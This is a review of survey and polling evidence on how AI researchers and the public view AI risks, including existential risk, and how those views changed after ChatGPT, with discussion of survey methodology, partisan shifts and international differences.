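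Another reason for caution is the "moving horizon" described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. This is a tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever the question comes up, though the data behind it are limited. The 2023 forecast was for 24 years ahead. A decade earlier, the respondents to Müller and Bostrom had given a median of 2040, though for a machine that needed to match people only in most professions.

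### Disputes over the survey

The Expert Survey has attracted a lot of criticism, and Grace answered much of it in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. One complaint is that its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also support work on existential risk. Grace replied that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to respondents, and she thought it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias only to introduce it again.

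This answers a charge of deliberate distortion, but researchers who worry about extinction tend to ask about it whoever funds them. Grace and her colleagues published the questions and anonymised data and registered their 2023 analysis in advance. Critics can therefore check the results, but they cannot learn how respondents would have answered questions that the researchers did not ask.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, objected to the choice of questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined a 2023 invitation to take part after reading them. He thought many took an existential-risk perspective and so promoted the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) also argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged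 knowledge of the future, and hides their uncertainty.

Grace pointed out that half the respondents considered everyday dangers such as misinformation before anything in the survey mentioned extinction. She agreed that the numbers are rough guesses, but she considers them useful because the survey disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. That holds whether the true median is 2, 5 or 10 per cent.

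Dietterich's refusal also illustrates a more serious problem, that people who dislike the questions may not take part. In the most extreme case, where every researcher who ignored the invitation considers the danger negligible, fewer than 9 per cent of those invited would put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5 per cent or more, compared with 58 per cent of respondents.

Nothing suggests that the truth is anywhere near that extreme. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who answered and 589 who did not. Women, industry researchers and authors with at least 1,000 citations were roughly two thirds as likely to take part as others, but these traits had little connection with opinions on risk, except that women expected less extreme outcomes. Of those who started the survey, 95 per cent finished, so the extinction questions drove few away.

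AI Impacts offers a better test. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of superhuman machines are unlikely to have taken the survey out of passion for the subject, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 per cent. Enthusiasts therefore did not produce the headline result. It is harder to rule out that sceptics stayed away. In 2024 Grace invited people who had declined the survey to explain why, but only twelve did, and two of them mentioned objections to this kind of research.

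People who write 5 per cent also may not mean it. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public gave estimates of existential risk almost a million times lower after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Grace replied that somebody who means one in a million would enter 0 or 1 per cent, not 5, and that many researchers entered 10 or 50. She also noted that people who had thought more about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with AI researchers.

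Grace concedes that the survey question covers permanent disempowerment as well as death, and that respondents' comments suggest many were not thinking mainly of literal extinction. Headlines about a "5 per cent risk of extinction" usually omit this.

### What worries researchers most

To avoid steering respondents towards catastrophe, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers to answer one question in their own words: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They wrote to 99,516 authors of AI papers in an online archive and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. The latest version of their paper dates from March 2026, but they collected the answers in June and July 2024.

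Researchers gave a wide range of answers. The UCL team sorted 3,718 of them by hand and found that malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and job losses (7.1). Hype was the main worry in 5.1 per cent of answers, and only 3.4 per cent named existential risk.

That last figure depends partly on how the team drew its categories. It counted "alignment and control", meaning whether AI follows human values and stays under human control, separately at 4.0 per cent. Advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety worries (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0) also had their own categories. Together with existential risk, these total at most 12 per cent, since one answer could belong to several categories. That would be slightly more than the share for malicious use, though many of these answers were not about extinction. Merging malicious use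 with misuse would produce a group of about 20 per cent. However the answers are grouped, most researchers worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI escaping control.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, answered "our survey suggests not". This goes too far, because asking people about their greatest worry doesn't reveal their other worries. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will one day cause extinction and a 90 per cent chance that fake videos will disrupt an election in her country within five years. She would answer "5 per cent" if asked for the probability of extinction, but "fake videos" if asked what worries her most. If every researcher thought as she does, the Expert Survey would report a median extinction probability of 5 per cent, and the UCL survey would find nobody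 whose main worry was extinction.

In their 2023 Expert Survey, the source of the well-known extinction estimate, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much concern eleven developments deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79 per cent, and then authoritarian control and AI that helps dangerous groups make weapons such as engineered viruses, both at 73 per cent.

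The two answers are consistent but puzzling together. A 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from fake videos. A researcher who took the number literally and worried in proportion to the expected harm would rank extinction first. Many researchers are probably not confident enough in the estimate to act on it, think the danger is too distant, or think they can do more about nearer problems. The 2023 respondents also thought it was important and difficult to keep AI from doing what people ask for instead of what they want, but most did not consider this problem more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

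About half the UCL respondents (51 per cent) agreed that AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5 per cent were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were less likely to worry most about hype (2 per cent against 10). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting AGI does not necessarily make a researcher cautious.

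O’Donovan and colleagues found more agreement between researchers and the public about the dangers than they had expected. From a list of possible harms, researchers chose the same top three as people in a 2023 British government survey: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Tech Brew (2025) gives the researchers' figures as 77, 65 and 59 per cent. The main disagreement was about benefits. Only 9 per cent of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, against 28 per cent of the British public. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers saw no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public. The comparison is only approximate because the researchers came from 92 countries, though those working in Britain gave similar answers to the rest.

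In another survey, which the UCL team summarises, Bao and colleagues found that 41 per cent of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21 per cent of the public.

The UCL survey also has weaknesses. Its stated response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who opened it, but the analysis uses answers from only about 4 per cent of the people invited. AI Impacts compares this with its own 15 per cent and notes that the UCL team reported no effort to measure who had not responded. The team offered no payment, and it acknowledges that people interested in such questions were more likely to respond. If the Expert Survey's response rate is a reason to doubt its results, the UCL survey's lower rate is a stronger reason to doubt its own.

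### Groups with other reasons to answer

Estimates of catastrophe vary much more between groups than between survey years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament asking participants to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among 88 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars. These figures should be lower than the Expert Survey's, since they leave out disempowerment and anything after 2100. But both groups answered the same question, so this does not explain why the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, but the experts know more about AI and the superforecasters have better records of predicting other events.

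The institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts. It asked members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had come closest to a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23 per cent. An early version of the report presented this figure as the probability of that scenario, but the institute restored the original wording after a critic pointed out the error. The two measures are different because an expert who is certain that progress will be slow can still expect a quarter of her colleagues to disagree.

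People who work on AI risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. People who think the danger is small seldom choose this career, and one critic complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared similar views.

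The question also differed from those in the other surveys because it did not specify AI as the cause. At least one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Others distinguished extinction from permanent disempowerment, including one who put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The group was less preoccupied with rogue machines than its reputation might suggest. Almost three quarters wanted more resources to address the danger of people using AI to seize power, while on average respondents leaned slightly towards reducing resources for the danger of AI taking over by itself.

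*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an even more worried group. The audience at a Harvard event answered nearly the same question as the 2023 researchers, and their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. More than two years of progress in AI may explain some of the difference, but the main reason is probably that these people had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction.

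AI experts disagree about the risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 77 per cent of the AI experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Safety researchers tended to disagree that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while academics and engineers both averaged more than 3.

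*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of 1,334 employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, with those of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Among the staff, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work.

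Among both Anthropic's employees and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and less about the consequences. The comparison covers abilities and jobs, so it cannot show whether the employees fear extinction more than the public does.

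### Did ChatGPT change researchers' minds?

The 2022 and 2023 rounds of the Expert Survey provide the best evidence, because the first took place shortly before ChatGPT's release and the second eleven months after. The table shows how answers changed across all three published rounds, using figures from Grace and colleagues. A dash marks a figure they do not give.

| Measure | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
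|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average chance of extremely bad outcomes | – | 14% | 9% |
| Researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median chance of extremely good outcomes | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Researchers who wanted more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year with an even chance of machines that can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

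Researchers became less hopeful and much more supportive of safety research between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release. After the release, their forecasts moved 13 years earlier, but the share who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome fell by ten percentage points. Samples of this size would rarely differ by more than about five points by chance.

The fall may partly reflect who completed the survey. In 2022 only 559 of the 738 participants answered this question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If the people who gave up in 2022 were less worried than the rest, the 2022 figure was too high. This could explain the whole fall only if no more than about 7 per cent of them would have answered 10 per cent or more, which is hard to believe. Adding four venues probably mattered little, since authors from the original two gave much the same answers in 2023 as the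 full sample.

Researchers could shorten their forecasts without changing their estimates of danger. The five-part question told them to assume that machines would match humans at some point and asked about the long-run result, so moving the date from 2060 to 2047 need not change the answer. Answers to the question about the next 100 years would be more sensitive to the date, but that question first appeared in 2023, so there are no earlier answers to compare. ChatGPT may therefore have made the danger feel more urgent to researchers without these surveys detecting it.

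A comparison over a longer period also shows no clear rise. The most-cited researchers whom Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2013 gave the worst outcome an average probability of 8 per cent, close to the 9 per cent average in 2023. Both surveys asked people to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, but they defined advanced AI differently, and the 2013 figure comes from 29 people.

The most recent published answers to a repeated question about existential risk, asked of similar samples, date from October 2023. The 25 per cent median among safety leaders in 2026 comes from different people answering a different question, so it is not evidence that researchers have become more worried since 2023. The 3 per cent in the UCL survey does not show that worry has declined either, because nobody had asked the same open question before.

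AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and promised in its October 2025 *FAQ* to publish the results soon, but it does not appear to have done so. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 1,321 answers from 2023 to represent AI researchers in a comparison with 241 language models. Those researchers gave their estimates less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so any change of mind in the three years since remains unmeasured.

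## How has public concern moved since ChatGPT?

Americans became much more worried about AI between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023. The overall level has hardly changed since, but there have been large shifts in opposite directions within the population. Adults under 30 and Democrats have become more worried since 2023, while Republicans and people aged 50 to 64 have become less so. Fear that AI could threaten human survival was widespread in September 2026, but pollsters have tracked it less consistently. People in most other countries are less worried than Americans, and in many of them people are mainly hopeful.

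### Polls before ChatGPT

People were uneasy about thinking machines long before most of them could use one. In 1963 interviewers asked about 3,000 American adults what they thought of computers, and Robert Lee analysed the answers in *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* (1970). He found one outlook in which computers were useful tools for science and business, and another in which they were "awesome thinking machines" that might do the work of human minds, which made people uncomfortable. The two outlooks were largely independent, so the same person could hold both.

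In Britain, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed 1,078 people for *Scary Robots* (2019). They described eight visions of a future with AI, four hopeful and four frightening, and asked people how they felt about each. Only one, in which AI made daily life easier, produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of the respondents thought AI meant robots.

Researchers cannot combine these results with today's polls into a single trend. Lee's respondents reacted to statements about computers, most of which they had never seen. The British respondents reacted to imagined futures, half of them designed to be frightening, and a neutral question about AI might well have drawn less concern. Both surveys show that people were uneasy before ChatGPT, but neither provides a baseline for measuring any rise since.

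Our World in Data, a research site that publishes long-run statistics, notes that most surveys about AI measure opinion at only one point in time. Two of the few exceptions are questions that the polling company YouGov repeats twice a year. One is how worried working Americans are that their own job will be automated, and the other is whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Neither measures concern about AI as a whole.

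### The jump of 2023

The best series for that purpose comes from Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. Since November 2021 it has asked Americans every year whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results in percentages:

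| Year | Mainly concerned | Mainly excited | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 18 | 45 |
| 2022 | 38 | 15 | 46 |
| 2023 | 52 | 10 | 36 |
| 2024 | 51 | 11 | 38 |
| 2025 | 50 | 10 | 38 |
| 2026 | 52 | 9 | 37 |

Pew uses a probability sample, which means it recruits people at random from the whole population instead of letting them sign up. The latest survey had 3,488 respondents, which gives it a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. The small changes since 2023 could therefore be due to chance, but the 14-point jump between 2022 and 2023 is too large to be.

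Pew carried out the 2022 survey in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the next one around the start of August 2023. The release thus made no visible difference at first, and the change came during the following seven and a half months. Most of the people who were mainly concerned had never used the chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 18 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, so even if all of them were mainly concerned, they made up only about a third of that group. The rest must have formed their opinion from something else, and news coverage of AI grew several times over in the same months.

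A change in wording weakens the series. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that the 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition that gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. These examples are harmless, so the older wording may have drawn milder answers. If Pew had already changed the wording by December 2022, the change made almost no difference, since the 2021 and 2022 results are nearly identical. If the change came later, it could account for part of the jump. Pew reports the results as one trend.

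The overall level of concern has stayed flat since 2023 only because age groups have moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and June 2026, the share who were mainly concerned fell from 59 to 47 per cent among people aged 50 to 64 and rose from 42 to 55 per cent among those under 30, leaving the younger group more concerned than the older one. Changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even though each age group is much smaller than the full sample. The share changed little among people aged 65 and over, from 61 to 59 per cent, and among those aged 30 to 49, from 48 to 51 per cent.

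Excitement about AI has fallen further among the young than in any other group. In 2021 a quarter of adults under 30 were more excited than concerned, and in 2026 only 11 per cent were. Some of the change reflects who belongs to the group, since a person who was 25 in 2021 had left it by 2026. But concern also rose among those aged 30 to 49, so the people who moved into that group were not unusually calm about AI.

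In Gallup's surveys for Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought that AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2024, when Pew's figure barely moved. The initial alarm may have eased a little on Gallup's measure, but people did not become enthusiastic. Roser reports that only 9 per cent of Gallup's respondents took a positive view of AI in May 2026, the same share that Pew found a month later.

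### How far the question shapes the answer

In 2026, Pew and Quinnipiac University found almost the same share of Americans with a negative view of AI, but very different shares with a positive one. In September, Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and harm led by 53 per cent to 34. In Pew's June survey, concern led excitement by 52 per cent to 9.

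The main difference is that Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 per cent chose, and Quinnipiac did not. From Pew's result to Quinnipiac's, the negative share rises by only one point, the positive share by 25 and the share with no opinion by about 11. Those increases add up to 37, the size of Pew's middle group. A plausible reading is that most people in the middle lean towards optimism when a pollster makes them choose, and that hardly any lean towards pessimism. The match is partly luck, because the pollsters questioned different people in different months, and "concerned" does not mean the same as expecting harm. Even so, it is a reason not to treat Pew's ratio as a count of AI's opponents and supporters.

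Answers also depend on the subject of the question. In February 2026 Gottfried and colleagues asked the same people what effect AI would have over the next 20 years, first on society and then on themselves. Both questions offered a middle answer, but responses were much less negative on balance when people were asked about themselves. A survey that Ipsos conducted in October for ABC News and the Washington Post, which Roser includes, gives the most lopsided result of all if one counts only the strongest answers.

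| Poll (2026) | What people judged | Negative (%) | Positive (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, October | Whether AI is extremely bad or extremely good for society | 17 | 2 | 8.5 |
| Pew, June | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52 | 9 | 5.8 |
| Pew, February | Effect on society over 20 years | 40 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Quinnipiac, September | Harm or good in day-to-day lives | 53 | 34 | 1.6 |
| Pew, February | Effect on the respondent over 20 years | 31 | 23 | 1.3 |

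Pessimists outnumber optimists in every row, but the margin ranges from barely a third to more than eight to one, depending on how the question is asked. Pew's ratio was about two to one in 2021. Apart from the change of wording, that figure can fairly be compared with Pew's later one, because both surveys offered the same answers.

All the polls in the table used probability samples. Many widely quoted polls, including YouGov's, use opt-in panels. YouGov pays people who sign up for its panel, then weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population in age, education and other traits (YouGov, 2026). Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, and some people click through a paid survey without reading it.

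Roser gives an extreme example from another subject. In an opt-in poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked its random panel the same question, 3 per cent did. Careless answers distort a poll most when the true share is small or the group is young. The rise in worry among young Americans would be much less convincing if it came from an opt-in panel.

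Estimates of how many people use AI also depend on the poll. YouGov found in March 2026 that 52 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over had used AI, and 73 per cent of those under 30. A month earlier, Pew had found that 49 per cent of all adults used chatbots. The results differ partly because YouGov asked about AI, which includes more than chatbots. They probably also differ because YouGov's respondents sign up to answer surveys online, and such people are likely to be more comfortable with computers than others their age.

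### Fear for human survival

In its September poll, Quinnipiac also asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Seventy-three per cent of respondents were concerned (38 per cent very and 35 per cent somewhat), while 14 per cent were not so concerned and 11 per cent were not concerned at all. The poll followed public warnings about AI agents escaping human control, which may have frightened people.

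The other answers give little support to that idea. In March, 55 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 53 per cent in September. The share that expected more good was 34 per cent both times. The two-point change is well within the error of such polls; the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), for example, reports a margin of about 3.5 points for its survey of 1,320 adults. The warnings may have made people fear for humanity without changing what they expected from AI in daily life. Nearly as many people may also have been concerned about human survival already in March. Quinnipiac does not appear to have asked about this before September, so its polls can't show whether that concern rose.

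The wording also makes it easy to agree. In "could potentially threaten", both "could" and "potentially" express possibility, and someone who thinks the danger very small can still be somewhat concerned about it. YouGov's question is harder to agree with. It asks how concerned people are, "if at all", that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. In April 2023, 19 per cent of the 20,810 American adults polled were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. In a follow-up poll, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did.

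The gap between YouGov's 46 per cent and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is not evidence of a rise in fear, because the two polls asked different questions and drew their samples differently. YouGov surveyed people who had joined a panel, while Quinnipiac called random telephone numbers. In YouGov's polls, fear of AI ending the human race increased during 2025, well before the warnings of September 2026.

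YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* divides the answers by political outlook. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned. By 2026, it was 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives. The opt-in panel is a smaller problem here than for a single poll result, because an influx of careless or unusually anxious people should have raised concern among conservatives too. The increase among liberals is therefore probably real, though its exact size is less certain.

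When YouGov asked in March 2026 about the danger that any technology would end the human race, 41 per cent of respondents were concerned. That was lower than the 46 per cent who had worried about AI alone in 2023, even though anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that some technology will. Opinion may have dipped and recovered between the two polls, but it is more likely that naming AI brings a particular danger to mind, much as naming a cause raised researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction.

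Several other polls in September 2026 found that most respondents took the danger seriously. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two thirds of respondents in one poll saw at least a moderate risk. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* cites a figure of 63 per cent from a poll for Politico on the odds of human extinction, which may be the same survey. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, a broader fear than extinction.

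Fewer people think AI is likely to cause human extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran in late May and early June. In the poll, 27 per cent thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

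There are explanations other than the headline's claim that these voters "don't care". The question about issues allowed only two answers, and AI was competing with issues such as prices and health care, which affect voters every week. Some may have thought extinction was centuries away, or that no politician could do anything about it. Others may have called it "likely" without having considered it before. A poll such as Quinnipiac's would count all of these people as concerned, so the share it reports is a poor guide to how many will vote or campaign on the issue.

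It is hard to tell whether September's concern lasted, because pollsters do not appear to have asked about human survival again. Questions about the pace of AI give some indication. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 per cent chose "too fast" in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In February, 63 per cent had told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. The two polls used different wording, so a small change could have gone unnoticed, but a large and lasting shift in opinion during September would probably have shown up, at least in answers about pace.

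### Which harms people put first

When Quinnipiac asked Americans in September which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2 per cent volunteered that they expected neither. AI researchers also name misuse more often than loss of control as their greatest worry.

A third is still a large minority for a danger that few people outside the field discussed ten years ago. But Quinnipiac gives no earlier result, so the question does not measure how the fear has grown. It also covers only deliberate harm and the actions of autonomous agents, which leaves out the most familiar worry, jobs.

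McClain and Park report that in June 2026, 71 per cent of Americans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. In both years, 5 per cent expected more jobs. The expectation of fewer jobs grew most among adults under 30, from 61 to 73 per cent, and general concern about AI has also risen most in this group. Employment is a plausible reason for their growing concern, especially as many of them are looking for a first job, but Pew did not ask them whether it was.

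During 2025, the share of Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell, even as fear of extinction increased in YouGov's polls. Worries about AI do not rise and fall together, so a poll on one cannot be used to measure the others.

Concern about privacy rivals concern about jobs. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3 per cent expected it to become more secure. YouGov's March survey, which asked about technology in general and not only AI, found more concern about ordinary harms than about human extinction. Misinformation concerned 84 per cent of respondents, loss of privacy 83 per cent, effects on children's development 79 per cent and government surveillance 76 per cent, while the end of the human race concerned 41 per cent.

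In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which studies reasoning and decision-making, asked Americans about 16 possible problems with AI. The suffering of AI systems worried them least, by a clear margin.

Each poll uses a different list of harms, so none gives a complete ranking. Across the polls, more people worry about harms they can already picture in their own lives than about catastrophe. Among catastrophic risks, the misuse of AI worries more people than machines acting by themselves.

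Most people also doubt that anybody is managing these dangers well. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for those companies even if that slowed AI down. Given four options on pace, 47 per cent wanted the companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The CBS poll had a similar result, with most people in favour of slowing development but not stopping it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, up from 62 per cent in 2024.

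### Use of AI

Americans' concern about AI has stayed the same even as more of them use chatbots. According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share who use chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, although Pew changed the question in between. Users are fairly content with the tools, and 30 per cent of all adults think chatbots help their productivity, while 5 per cent think chatbots hurt it.

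Younger adults also combine greater use of AI with greater concern about it. Among adults under 50, 57 per cent use ChatGPT, compared with 28 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Yet 48 per cent of adults under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Younger people are also more likely to expect a negative effect on themselves.

These averages for whole groups don't show that using AI makes people anxious, because the heaviest users within the younger group could still be the most optimistic. Comparing political groups suggests the opposite. YouGov found in March 2026 that people who called themselves very liberal were more likely to have tried AI than those who were very conservative (71 per cent against 61), but less likely to use it regularly (18 against 28). Liberals are also the group in which fear for humanity has grown.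 Regular use may calm people, or people who distrust AI may try it once and stay away. A survey that followed the same people over several years could separate these explanations.

### The party shift in the United States

Concern about AI used to be more common on the American right. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) notes that in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited was about 15 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By June 2025 the gap had closed. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* puts the share at 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats. A year later, Roser reports, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were mainly concerned.

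Both parties contributed to this reversal. In 2023, 52 per cent of the whole country was mainly concerned, so a 15-point gap implies nearly 60 per cent of Republicans and about 45 per cent of Democrats. Republican concern has therefore dropped by roughly ten points since then, and Democratic concern has risen by about as much. The two changes cancelled out, which is another reason the national figure looks so stable.

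The partisan gap is wider on questions about how serious the danger is. In a poll of 18–21 September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. Democrats and Republicans were 24 points apart, against 7 in Pew's June survey. The warnings of that month may have widened the gap, but the two surveys' questions are too different to say so with confidence.

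One explanation for the shift is the change of government. The Washington Times (2026) connects it with President Trump's administration, which has promoted AI and reversed earlier federal oversight. People often judge a technology partly by who supports it, and Pew also found that Democrats had overtaken Republicans in doubting that the government could regulate AI effectively. The timing fits, since the old gap still existed in 2023 and had disappeared within months of Trump taking office. If this is the main cause, the gap should narrow or reverse under a Democratic president.

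The Washington Times also cites the Axios Harris poll of May 2026, in which 44 per cent of Republicans and 35 per cent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. The Democratic figure seems to conflict with Pew's figures, which show Democrats becoming more concerned. They can both be true if about a third of Democrats became more positive while a larger share became more negative. But people are poor at remembering what they thought a year ago, so repeated polls are better evidence of change than asking people whether their opinion has changed.

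Party is still a weak predictor of a person's concern about AI. Clearer Thinking's October 2025 study found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, and that all the personal characteristics it examined together explained only 8 per cent of the variation between respondents. The study came a few months after Pew had found Republicans and Democrats equally concerned, and the link between party and concern may be stronger now. Even so, nearly half of Republicans were mainly concerned in June 2026, and only about one in ten people in either party were mainly excited.

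### Other countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covered 25 countries, found that about half of people in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned. The share was only 19 per cent in India and 16 per cent in South Korea, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). No more than three in ten people were mainly excited in any country, even where concern was low, and in many countries the largest group was equally concerned and excited.

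Two surveys of 37 countries, published within a week of each other in September 2026, seemed to give opposite results. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that respondents to Pew's survey were pessimistic about AI's effects on both employment and inequality. *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (TechSpot, 2026) adds that the United States was the third most pessimistic country on jobs. In Gallup's survey, however, positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

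The two results are compatible, because Pew's headline is about jobs and Gallup's is about feelings, and a person can enjoy using AI while expecting it to put people out of work. Gallup also limited some of its results to people who had heard of AI, who may view it more favourably than the rest. In this group, majorities in 25 countries expected AI to improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 expected it to be good for their country. Like Americans, people elsewhere are more hopeful about themselves than about society.

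Whether a country is worried or hopeful about AI is more closely related to its wealth than to its location. Pew found concern especially widespread in high-income countries, and *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that expecting job losses was more common there than in middle-income countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) also describes high levels of worry in Western countries. One possible reason is that more people in rich countries do office work that AI can already imitate, while people in poorer countries may see it as a cheap substitute for doctors or teachers they lack. South Korea is an exception, since it is rich but had the lowest level of concern in Pew's 2025 survey.

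There is much less evidence of change over time outside the United States. Pew's 2026 survey found that concern had grown in some of the countries it covered, and that more people had heard of AI. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry in September 2026, but during a week of prominent warnings about the technology, so the increase may be temporary. Pew's two international surveys were a year apart and both came long after ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show whether concern jumped in other countries in 2023 as it did in the United States.

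## How did warnings from inside the field become a public argument?

In March 2023 thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems. Two months later the heads of three leading AI companies signed a warning about human extinction. Some critics said these warnings distracted from the harm AI was already doing, and others said the danger was imaginary. In the best experiment on the subject, warnings about extinction did not make people worry less about present harms. The warnings reached their largest audience in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and senior colleagues publicly agreed with him.

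### The six-month pause

The March letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark had co-founded. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not agree quickly.

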